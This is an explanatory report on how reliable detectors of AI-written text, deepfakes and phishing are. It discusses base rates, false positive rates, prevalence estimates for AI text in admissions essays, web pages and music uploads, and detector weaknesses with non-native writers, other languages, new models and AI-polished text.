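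Early text detectors often raised false alarms on the same essays. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. If the errors had been independent, all seven detectors would have flagged about three of the same essays at most. They all flagged 18, and those essays were especially predictable, a feature several of the detectors relied on.

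Detectors can also miss the same AI texts, which makes a second clean result less reassuring. On one benchmark in the study by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open Pangram model missed, but only 4% of those the open model caught.

### When to act on a flag

Whether to act on a flag also depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the flagged item really is AI or phishing. C_FP is the cost of acting against a genuine item, and C_FN is the cost of not acting against a real target. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, and that of not acting is p × C_FN. It is therefore better to act when

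p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a school considers punishing an honest student 19 times as bad as missing an AI essay, it should punish only when p is above 95%. After a flag from the detector in the table, p reaches that level only if the base rate is at least 17%. The school can use a lower bar for a milder response. If a needless conversation with an honest student is no worse than missing an AI essay, the bar for a conversation is at most 50%.

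For phishing, a missed attack is often worse than a false alarm. If a stolen password is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary warning, a filter should warn whenever p is above 1%. Warnings that are right only 8% of the time could be worth showing if people keep taking them seriously. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this problem in network security, where acting on every signal is costly because hackers are rare, but a system is useless if everyone ignores its signals.

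The cost rule also affects where the threshold should be. A score justifies action only if its own likelihood ratio is above

(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

When the base rate drops from 10% to 1%, the likelihood ratio needed for the same confidence in a flag is eleven times as high. A vendor that uses one threshold for every customer will therefore get it wrong for many of them.

The hard part is deciding how much weight to give each kind of error, which is a value judgement. A false accusation mostly harms the honest student, while a missed case of AI use may harm classmates who did their own work.

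### Are most flags false?

Critics sometimes argue that honest work is so much more common than AI work that most flags must be false. By the formula for the PPV, this is true only when

π < FPR / (TPR + FPR)

If a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, most of its flags are false when the base rate is below 1.1%. With an FPR of 0.01%, most are false only when the base rate is below about 1 in 9,000.

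Northern Illinois University calculates that first-year students in the United States write about 22.35 million essays, so an FPR of 1% could produce 223,500 false flags if humans wrote them all. That count is a good reason to worry about honest students, but it doesn't show what share of flags is false. If AI wrote 10% of those essays, a detector with the same FPR and a TPR of 90% would raise about 201,000 false flags and 2.01 million correct ones.

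The admissions data show how much more reliable a flag can be when AI writing is common. In the years before ChatGPT, GPTZero's strict setting flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of essays, and all of those flags are assumed to be false. In 2025, the same setting flagged 29.4% of essays. The share of flags that are false is at most the FPR divided by the share of essays flagged. If the FPR was still 0.3%, at most about 1% of the 2025 flags were false. The FPR may have risen since the earlier years, for instance if applicants now write more like chatbots. Even if it was 3%, at least about nine in ten flags would be correct.

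Critics are right that most flags are false when the target is rare. If only one video in a million were a deepfake, a detector that caught 90% of deepfakes and wrongly flagged 1% of real videos would raise about 11,000 false flags for every correct one.

### From a population to one person

The base rate of a class is only a starting point for judging one student. A student's prior is the probability that they used AI, given everything known before the check, and it can be far from the base rate.

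What a flag means also depends on which group the person is compared with. In the 2025 admissions data, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56.1% of all applicants, 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Younger applicants also had higher rates. Each group that a young international applicant belongs to would give a different prior, and none of these rates measures what that applicant did. Many people would also think it unfair to suspect someone more because of their nationality, even if the average were accurate.

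Strong evidence makes the choice of group less important. If the priors were 69.3% and 38.6%, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 would raise them to 99.5% and 98.3%. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise them only to 82% and 56%, leaving most of the gap between them.

Other evidence changes the odds in the same way as a flag. Suppose a flag raises the probability that a student used AI from 10% to 91%. The student then shows a version history in which the essay grew over several evenings. If honest students are ten times as likely as AI users to have such a history, the probability falls back to 50%. Schnell also suggests asking the student to explain an argument or apply it to a new example. A teacher can base each question on the last answer, whereas a detector has only the finished text. These methods can also fail, because students can fake drafts and a nervous student may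 badly explain an essay they wrote themselves.

If the teacher's suspicion and the detector's flag both come from the same habits of style, multiplying their likelihood ratios counts the same evidence twice. Even a very high probability that AI produced the text doesn't settle whether the student broke a rule, which Schnell treats as a separate step.

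## How common AI text, deepfakes and phishing are

The probability that a flag is correct (its PPV) depends on the base rate, which usually nobody knows. Counting flags doesn't reveal the base rate, because some flags are false and the detector misses some AI items. But we can correct the count if we know the detector's error rates.

Let F be the share of all items that the detector flags, which is the denominator of the PPV formula:

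F = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives

π = (F − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. In the invented class of 1,000 essays, the detector flagged 9.9%. With an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90%, the formula gives 10%, which is right. With the wrong error rates, the same flags give other answers:

| Assumed FPR | Assumed TPR | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10.0% |
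| 1% | 60% | 15.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.8% |

A wrong TPR multiplies the estimate by about the same factor whether AI essays are common or rare. A wrong FPR adds or subtracts percentage points, which distorts the estimate most when AI essays are rare. If AI wrote only 1% of the essays, the detector would flag 1.89% of all essays. A school that believed the FPR was 2% would get a negative estimate, and one that believed it was 0.5% would get 1.6%.

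The FPR is easier to measure than the TPR because there is plenty of text from before ChatGPT. Measuring the TPR requires texts that are known to be AI-written and that resemble what people now produce with AI, and collections of such texts go out of date quickly.

### Admissions essays

The 7,462 applications that Isley and colleagues studied cover six admissions cycles. They could treat flags from the first three as false because ChatGPT came out only one day before the deadline of the 2022 cycle. From 2023, applicants had to attest that they had not used generative AI. The table gives the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay:

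| Cycle | GPTZero "AI", high confidence | Pangram "AI" | Pangram "AI" or "Mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 17.4% | 47.1% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 45.9% | 63.0% |

The average false positive rate per applicant over the first three cycles was 0.8% for GPTZero's strict label and 0.3% for Pangram's "AI" label. If GPTZero caught 90% of the applicants who used AI in 2025, the corrected share of applicants who used it is (56.1 − 0.8) / (90 − 0.8), or about 62%.

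The 90% true positive rate is an assumption. Isley and colleagues could not measure the rate because they didn't know which applicants had used AI. If it were 70%, the estimate would be 80%. Sampling error would change the estimate by only about three percentage points either way.

The same assumed TPR also can't be right for both detectors. If Pangram's "AI" label caught 90% of the same applicants, the corrected share would be 51%. For that share to be 62%, the label would have to catch only about 74% of them. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since the two companies may separate "AI" from "Mixed" differently.

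That line matters here because the programme also banned partial use of AI. GPTZero's loosest setting, which includes "Mixed" verdicts at any confidence, flagged 75.6% of applicants in 2025. Its FPR was about 6%, so with a TPR of 90% the corrected share is 83%. The trend also depends on which labels are counted. The share of applicants with an essay that Pangram labelled "AI" rose by more than ten points between 2024 and 2025, while the share with either an "AI" or a "Mixed" essay fell slightly.

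Preparing the text also affected the count. When Isley and colleagues removed headers and essay prompts before running the detectors, the verdict changed on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI.

Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher FPR for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is much better than the 61.3% FPR on essays by non-native speakers in the 2023 experiment with older detectors. Still, an FPR of 0.8% means GPTZero wrongly flagged only a few dozen applicants in three cycles, too few to rule out a modest difference between groups. The much higher flag rate among international applicants in 2025 could also partly reflect a higher TPR for that group, which the study could not check.

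Asking people to judge the essays would not have given a better estimate. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI. The true authorship was unknown, so their ratings were compared with GPTZero's labels, giving an AUROC of 0.70. The office did not run a detector on applications, but in 2023 and 2024 each flagged essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for about 400 applicant characteristics. Officers may have recognised AI writing and marked it down, though unmeasured differences between applicants could also explain some of the gap.

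### Text on the web

Visokay and colleagues applied a similar correction to 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web roughly once a month. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

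To measure false positives, the researchers ran their detectors on 30 snapshots from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The open Pangram model had a false positive rate of 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones. If they had instead used the 1% rate from benchmark texts, with a true positive rate of 72%, their correction would have wrongly found AI text on about 5% of the English-only pages and 39% of the bilingual ones.

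The researchers had to measure the detector's true positive rate (TPR) on collections of labelled AI text. Some of these overlapped with the detector's training data, and leaving those out lowered its TPR on fully AI-generated English text from 89.9% to 72.5%. Keeping them would have made the prevalence estimate about 20% too low. For other languages the TPR was only 36.3%, measured on text from 2023-era models. At that rate, each additional percentage point of flagged pages adds nearly three points to the estimate, so an error in the TPR changes the estimate a lot. The estimate for pages with no English was 17.0%, but other reasonable versions of the statistical model gave figures from 13.3% to 18.4%. The English-only estimate of 32.8% hardly changed under those versions.

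Error rates measured on old pages and benchmarks may also be wrong for the web of 2026, so the model lets each rate shift once, after 2021. Without any shift, the overall estimate is 27.7%, but the model fits the data much worse. When the researchers instead let the false positive rate change gradually in a smaller trial, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. A rising flag rate can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and it isn't possible to tell which from the flags alone.

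The published 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, is therefore too narrow as a guide to how uncertain the figure is. A second detector, Binoculars, helped less than one might hope. Of the English pages that the Pangram model flagged in the latest snapshots, Binoculars also flagged only 8% to 13%, so the result rests mostly on one detector. (Pangram also gave the researchers free credits, but had no say in the study.)

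#### Which pages count

A very different number comes from Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), which also used the open Pangram model on Common Crawl pages. The model flagged 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Pew did not correct for errors, and the two studies counted different pages:

| Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English-language pages, July 2026 (Pew) | 10%, uncorrected |
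| Of those, pages dated after ChatGPT's release (Pew) | 35%, uncorrected |
| English-only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 32.8%, corrected |
| Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 23.6%, corrected |

Correcting for detector errors can't plausibly explain the gap between 10% and 32.8% on its own. Pew Research Center found that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and it treats those flags as mostly false positives. At that false positive rate, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages for the true share to be 32.8%.

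Much of the difference probably comes from the text requirement. Only 58% of pages captured by Common Crawl have 500 characters of main text after menus and other standard elements are removed. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the model would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English-language pages without that clean-up. They say this range "brackets" Pew's figure, but Pew's figure is 10%, which is below the range. The studies may also have used different thresholds, which would help explain why the false positive rate was about 1% in one and 4.5% in the other.

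The 35% figure is more relevant to someone checking a recent article, because most snapshots still contain many pages written years ago. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical of new ones. Visokay and colleagues also estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain AI text, compared with 6.1% of .edu and 5.8% of .gov pages. They cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found signs of AI in roughly 9%.

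The estimated share of AI text was 11.6% on the few hundred domains with the strongest links from the rest of the web, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected 90% of domains, which are mostly small businesses, local groups and personal sites. A reader who mostly visits well-known sites will therefore come across less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

### Music uploads, streams and playlists

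The gap between how much AI content exists and how much people consume is much wider in music. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the streaming service receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These made up more than half of all uploads on peak days in June 2026, but AI tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams.

AI tracks' share of streams on Deezer overstates how much people listen to them. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent: someone had manipulated the play counts, typically to collect royalties. If 85% were also fraudulent in 2026, genuine plays of AI tracks would be about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

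Deezer keeps AI music's share of streams down by removing AI tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists. By October 2026 it had removed more than 42 million tracks from them, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). A service that recommended AI tracks could have the same uploads but a much higher share of AI streams.

In November, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported from Deezer's internal data that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users think they have none. AI music could still be a small share of streams, because a person with one AI track among hundreds counts toward the 57%.

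These figures have different uses. A distributor screening new tracks needs the share of uploads, while a listener wondering about the song now playing needs something closer to the share of streams.

Deezer says that its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If those rates are right, its count of AI uploads hardly needs correcting. But these are the company's own figures for a product it sells, and the detector works best on music from generators it has examples of, such as Suno and Udio. If people switch to unfamiliar generators, the detector could miss more AI tracks without Deezer noticing, and the count would be too low.

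### Deepfakes

For deepfakes, the available numbers are mostly counts of incidents, which don't give a base rate. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, collected figures from hotlines, police reports and the press:

| Channel | What the sources report | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated child sexual abuse videos | The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, assessed 3,443 in 2025 and 13 in 2024 | None given, such as all abuse videos assessed |
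| Sexual deepfakes in South Korean schools, shared mainly in encrypted chats | More than 500 schools affected in 2024 | None given for images or messages |
| Cloned voices and live impersonation | Complaints to the FBI that mention synthetic media rose more than tenfold over several years | None given for calls or complaints |
| Political video | No documented case of a deepfake video deciding a national election in 2024 | Elections in the US, India, Indonesia, the UK and the EU; no count of videos |

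The jump from 13 to 3,443 videos is alarming, and a change that large is unlikely to come only from better reporting. But it doesn't show what share of a platform's uploads are abusive deepfakes. Counts also depend on who reports what. Raza writes of thousands of victims in the South Korean case, while one of the news reports cited for it gives the year's total as 799 students and 31 teachers. Many victims may never have come forward. Raza also notes that some voice fraud cases are counted within broader statistics on business email fraud.

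The closest thing to a rate comes from the designers of the DeepFake Detection Challenge, who suggested in 2020 that there may be fewer than one deepfake per million real videos. That estimate predates most of today's consumer generators and applies to video collections in general. Someone who gets a call from a "grandson" asking for bail money needs to know the share of cloned voices among calls like that one, which could be much higher than the share among all phone calls.

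#### What detection research prepared for

Raza mainly argues that researchers spent years preparing for deepfake videos of politicians and celebrities, while most of the harm came from sexual images of private people and voice scams. Raza sorted 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) dealt with videos of public figures and 111 dealt with audio, nearly all of it recorded in advance. One paper dealt with sexual images made by the victim's peers, one with fakes spread through messaging apps, and none with live calls. Ten of the 13 most used benchmarks consisted of public-figure videos.

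Error rates measured on clean celebrity videos are a poor guide to how reliably a consumer tool can check a compressed phone call. A family that wants to check such a call has no well-established base rate, and no true positive or false positive rate measured under similar conditions.

Raza presents some of the evidence as stronger than it is. Raza sorted the papers by keyword without checking a sample by hand, and searched few of the security conferences where work on scams and abuse is more likely to appear. The number of papers on a topic is also a crude measure of how well prepared a field is. Critics could add that detectors may have stopped political deepfakes from doing damage. Raza replies that journalists and ordinary users, not detection software, exposed most of the known cases, and that platforms have published no evidence of detectors working at that scale. Raza accepts that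 the political threat may not have arrived yet, but thinks this can't justify focusing most of the effort on it while other harms are growing.

### Phishing

Raza's figures cover deepfake fraud and don't give the share of ordinary emails that are phishing. That share depends on where in the delivery process it is measured. Suppose an office is sent 10,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing. The email provider's filter stops 95 of those and lets all the genuine mail through. The base rate is 1% before filtering, but only 5 of the 9,905 emails that reach the inboxes are phishing, or about 1 in 2,000.

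If a second tool scans the inboxes, a much larger share of its flags would therefore be false alarms. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, about 48% of its flags would be correct on the original mail, but only about 4% on what the filter let through. The better the first filter is, the lower the base rate for the second. Using the base rate for all emails sent would make the inbox tool look far more trustworthy than it is, and counts of blocked messages don't show how many got through.

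Phishing also has no early period comparable to the one that made the admissions and web studies possible. Fraudsters were sending phishing emails long before ChatGPT, so a company can't treat every flag on old mail as false. People have to check a random sample of messages, including unflagged ones. At a phishing rate of 1 in 2,000, a sample of 10,000 inbox emails would contain only about five phishing messages.

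## How well AI text detectors perform

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI published a free online classifier for AI-written text. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI text and flagged 9% of the human text, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). It was therefore about three times as likely to flag AI text as human text (a likelihood ratio of about 3). At that ratio, in a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, only about one flag in four would be correct. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

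Other early detectors did much worse on some writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test, by non-native speakers and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays but only 5% of the eighth-graders' essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

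The researchers suspected that the detectors were flagging essays for low perplexity, since people with a small vocabulary tend to choose predictable words. They asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays the vocabulary of a native speaker, and the average flag rate fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. The detectors were reacting to vocabulary, and they flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays even though an AI had now edited them.

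### Unedited English text

Later audits of commercial tools found far fewer errors. In their 2025 Chicago audit, Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial products on 1,992 human passages in six genres and the same number from each of four models: GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each cell shows the FPR followed by the highest miss rate for any of the four models, using thresholds tuned to each genre.

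| Genre (average length) | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (80 words) | 0.5%, 0.5% | 2.4%, 5.0% | 1.7%, 1.6% |
| Restaurant reviews (133 words) | 0.8%, 2.0% | 1.0%, 7.0% | 2.2%, 4.5% |
| Blogs (199 words) | 0.0%, 1.0% | 0.5%, 4.5% | 0.0%, 2.1% |
| News (460 words) | 0.1%, 0.3% | 1.0%, 1.7% | 0.3%, 1.0% |
| Résumés (790 words) | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.1%, 0.0% |
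| Novels (967 words) | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.5%, 3.2% | 0.3%, 0.6% |

Error rates were mostly highest on the short reviews. On passages under 50 words, the false positive rate reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero in the worst genre, and OriginalityAI rejected some passages. GPTZero missed 44% of the very short news items written by Claude Opus 4, apparently four out of nine.

Pangram was the only tool that caught nearly all the AI text while keeping false positives to 0.5% or less. At that limit, it missed 0.1% to 0.4% of the AI text, depending on the model, while OriginalityAI missed 0.8% to 23% and GPTZero missed all of it. A fourth detector, an open-source classifier trained on output from the old GPT-2 model, flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

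This test was fairly easy. The human passages came from public collections such as Yelp reviews and Project Gutenberg novels, so some may have been in a vendor's training data. Some of the AI text was also a poor imitation of its genre. One short passage that the paper prints as an example is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write jokes that might hurt people.

Epoch AI's 2026 test used newer models and 495 human passages from archived blogs, short stories and scientific papers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, but Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), 16 of them fiction. In the Chicago audit, Originality.ai's detector had flagged only 0.1% of human passages at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Both the product version and the texts had changed, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

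Smaller comparisons found similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public benchmark, and neither tool flagged any. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and found that Originality.ai leaned towards labelling text as AI, which increased both its correct and false flags.

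Epoch AI also measured how often the tools missed AI text. With prompts as simple as "Write a short story about a lost dog", no tool missed more than 2 of 297 AI passages. Epoch AI then gave the models five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest genre to detect, with miss rates of 24% to 29%. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

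These figures count "Mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as catches would lower the miss rates for the imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. Either way, a clean result is weaker evidence when the writer may have asked the AI to sound like a particular person.

### Non-native writers

After the 2023 study, the detection company Turnitin said it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin was assessing its own product, but the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, which used essays of 250 to 500 words, also found no gap. The applicants in that study probably write better English than most learners, so this result may not hold for beginners.

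The perplexity explanation also doesn't hold in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared 450 Czech essays by non-native learners with 450 by native schoolchildren. The learners' essays were less predictable on average. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammar mistakes make it less so, and Czech has many word endings that learners can get wrong. When the researchers measured the original English essays the same way, they reproduced the 2023 result that the TOEFL essays were more predictable than the American ones.

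Researchers tested three kinds of detector, including a commercial product, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. The simplest detector flagged 8.7% of essays by language learners and 6.2% of essays by schoolchildren, a difference that could be due to chance. The same detector flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. It had been trained on news, magazines and books, and the unfamiliar genre caused far more false alarms than the writers' first language did.

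Comparing two groups of writers can't fully separate the effect of language from those of topic, age and genre. *Style as a Confound* avoids this problem by comparing 135,389 manuscripts by non-native authors before and after a native-speaking editor revised them. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the editing did not consistently make flags rarer, which it should have done if detectors simply penalised non-native English. It lowered the FPR of one open detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Binoculars flagged almost nothing before or after editing.

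The study covers 13 open detectors and no commercial ones. One of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. It shows that a good human editor can change a detector's result in either direction.

The bias found in 2023 was real and very large for the tools and essays tested. None of the later studies found a bias close to that size in a current commercial product, though they can't rule out a smaller one. Researchers have studied other groups of writers much less. For autistic writers, *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* could cite only anecdotes.

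### Languages other than English

A detector that works well in English may be useless in another language. In October 2026, none of Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram listed Kazakh as a supported language. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five popular English-trained detectors that a Kazakh university could download for free instead.

On 1,530 human passages from before ChatGPT, the five detectors had false positive rates (FPRs) of 0%, 12%, 26%, 59% and 81%. The detector with no false positives also caught no AI text. The one that flagged 81% usually gave human passages higher scores than AI passages. If 5% of submissions were AI-written, 97% of its flags would be false. Resetting the thresholds to a target FPR of 1% on Kazakh text didn't help, as none of the five detectors caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages.

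Some of the human-written passages were poor. Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a random sample of 52 and judged only 33 valid, because others were cut off or read like machine translation. But the worst detector flagged 28 of those 33 as AI, so the poor passages don't explain its errors.

Training on Kazakh text helped a lot. Ozaman's own detector wrongly flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85% of the text from models in its training data, but only 61% from two Kazakh-built models it hadn't seen. These figures somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because Ozaman chose the final design after seeing the test results.

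*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which introduces a rival method, tested detectors on 18 languages. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which rely on word probabilities, largely failed on scripts such as Arabic, Chinese and Greek, and on languages with many accented letters, such as Polish. Language models tend to break words in these languages into more, smaller pieces, which makes the probabilities less stable.

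Commercial classifiers do better on non-English text, but not as well as they do in English. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English AI text, while the open Pangram model caught 36%. All of that text came from 2023 models. Pangram 4 falsely flagged two of 20,100 old web pages in a sample that included many languages, which suggests that its main weakness outside English is missing AI text.

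### New language models

Vendors train detectors on text from existing language models, but new models keep coming out. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how this affects detection. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then wrote a new one from them.

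The researchers trained their own detectors on these rewrites and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version they were checking caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. The researchers then trained detectors only on a company's earlier versions, as a vendor would have to on the day a new model comes out. For 18 of 20 versions, these detectors still caught more than 85% of the rewrites, but they caught only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

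Detection therefore dropped suddenly at a few releases rather than declining steadily over time, and the two worst drops came at the versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their closest predecessor. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward, while one trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by the much later Qwen3.8. Detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI versions also caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, which matters because submissions can contain text from both old and new models.

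One way to cover every version is to keep a separate detector for each. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 at once and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites but flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, compared with about 1% for each detector alone. Independent errors would have produced a rate of about 21%, so the detectors shared some false alarms. A single detector trained on a mix of rewrites from all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, although its training data included examples of them.

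The commercial detector Pangram 3.3.2 performed more like the second design. It flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, an FPR of 0.02%. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for rewrites by GPT-5 to 79.8% for rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, with no clear trend by model release date. It missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. These miss rates count a text as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human, which is the definition most favourable to the product.

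Those miss rates apply only to short scientific abstracts, and the study left out Claude and Gemini. Pangram retired the tested version, 3.3.2, on September 30, 2026, so readers can no longer use it. Jabarian and Imas had expected results to go out of date and recommended regular public audits. Nakajima and Mizuno's results suggest repeating the tests whenever an important new model appears, since a yearly audit could miss a sudden drop in detection for months.

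### Text that AI edited

Most of the tests so far compare text that a person wrote alone with text that an AI wrote. Many people instead write a draft and ask an AI to improve it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a study from the University of Notre Dame, tested this on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half were from 2013–15 and the rest from 2023–25. Gemini 3 Flash made three new versions of each: it refined the abstract, refined it with the full article as context, or wrote a new abstract from the article. The table shows the share of each version that the detectors flagged:

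| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Refined | 64% | 38% | 80% | 49% |
| Refined with the article as context | 80% | 45% | 82% | 51% |
| New abstract from the article | 97% | 84% | 97% | 85% |

Neither tool flagged any of the 306 older, original abstracts, but Pangram flagged 64% of the same abstracts after Gemini refined them. Both tools missed more than 96% of the output from commercial rewriting software.

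Karr and colleagues treat the refined abstracts as a stand-in for help that many guidelines allow, and conclude that detectors penalize honest writers. But they asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, without limiting the changes to grammar. A school that allows spelling and grammar checks might well object to that much rewriting. The researchers acknowledge that the refined versions aren't verified as grammar-only edits.

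Other studies found similar jumps, including after smaller changes. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025), Originality.ai flagged 8% of 400 human-written articles. When language models polished the same articles with an instruction to change about 10% of the text, it flagged 88% of the versions from each of two models. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment in which detectors classified 97% to 100% of human-written letters as human but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them, mostly without high confidence.

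#### Flags on recent originals

Karr and colleagues don't count the flags on 15% and 9% of the 2023–25 abstracts as confirmed false positives. These abstracts are the published originals, but their authors may have used AI, and nobody recorded whether they did.

The figures fit that explanation quite well. Suppose the FPR was still zero and some authors had used AI to refine their abstracts as Gemini had refined the older ones. Pangram caught 64% of the abstracts Gemini refined, so its flag rate of 15% would mean that AI had refined about 23% of the recent ones. GPTZero caught 38%, so its flag rate of 9% would mean about 24%. The two estimates are nearly the same even though the flag rates are very different. This doesn't prove that the flags are correct, and it can't show which authors used AI.

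Flag rates also varied widely by discipline. Pangram flagged 2% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of the recent theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores, and they warn that detectors may be unfair to the humanities and social sciences. But the tools flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, so the normal style of those fields can't easily explain the difference. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or their style may have changed.

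#### When two detectors disagree

Karr and colleagues measured agreement between Pangram and GPTZero with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the originals and Gemini's versions, kappa was 0.50 for the older abstracts and 0.54 for the recent ones. Neither tool flagged any of the older originals, so for that period they disagreed only about text that AI had written or edited. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts and GPTZero 38%, so they disagreed on at least a quarter of them.

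Every time Pangram flagged one of these abstracts and GPTZero didn't, the flag was correct. If the two tools disagree in this way about an essay, that doesn't show that Pangram's flag is a false alarm. The tools may use different thresholds, and GPTZero misses edited text more often.

The gap can be much wider between detectors that work differently. Visokay and colleagues used 258 texts that people had co-written with a language model. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of them, and Binoculars flagged 34%. On a large English benchmark, the open Pangram model's misses were less closely correlated with those of Binoculars (0.27) than with those of Pangram 4 (0.43).

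#### What a flag can and can't answer

Karr and colleagues describe one student who works out an essay's claims and uses a language model to refine the wording, and another who has the model write the whole draft. A detector will often flag both essays. Both flags are correct if the detector is meant to identify whether AI was involved in the wording, and the best current tools do this well for longer English texts. Pangram scored AI-refined abstracts from 2013–15 higher than unrefined ones 98% of the time.

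Whether either student broke a rule depends on what the rule allows. GPTZero counts AI-polished text as AI, which suits a total ban, such as the one in the admissions programme that Isley and colleagues studied. If the rule allows polishing, the same flag doesn't show a violation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* concludes that such a rule can't currently be enforced in scientific peer review.

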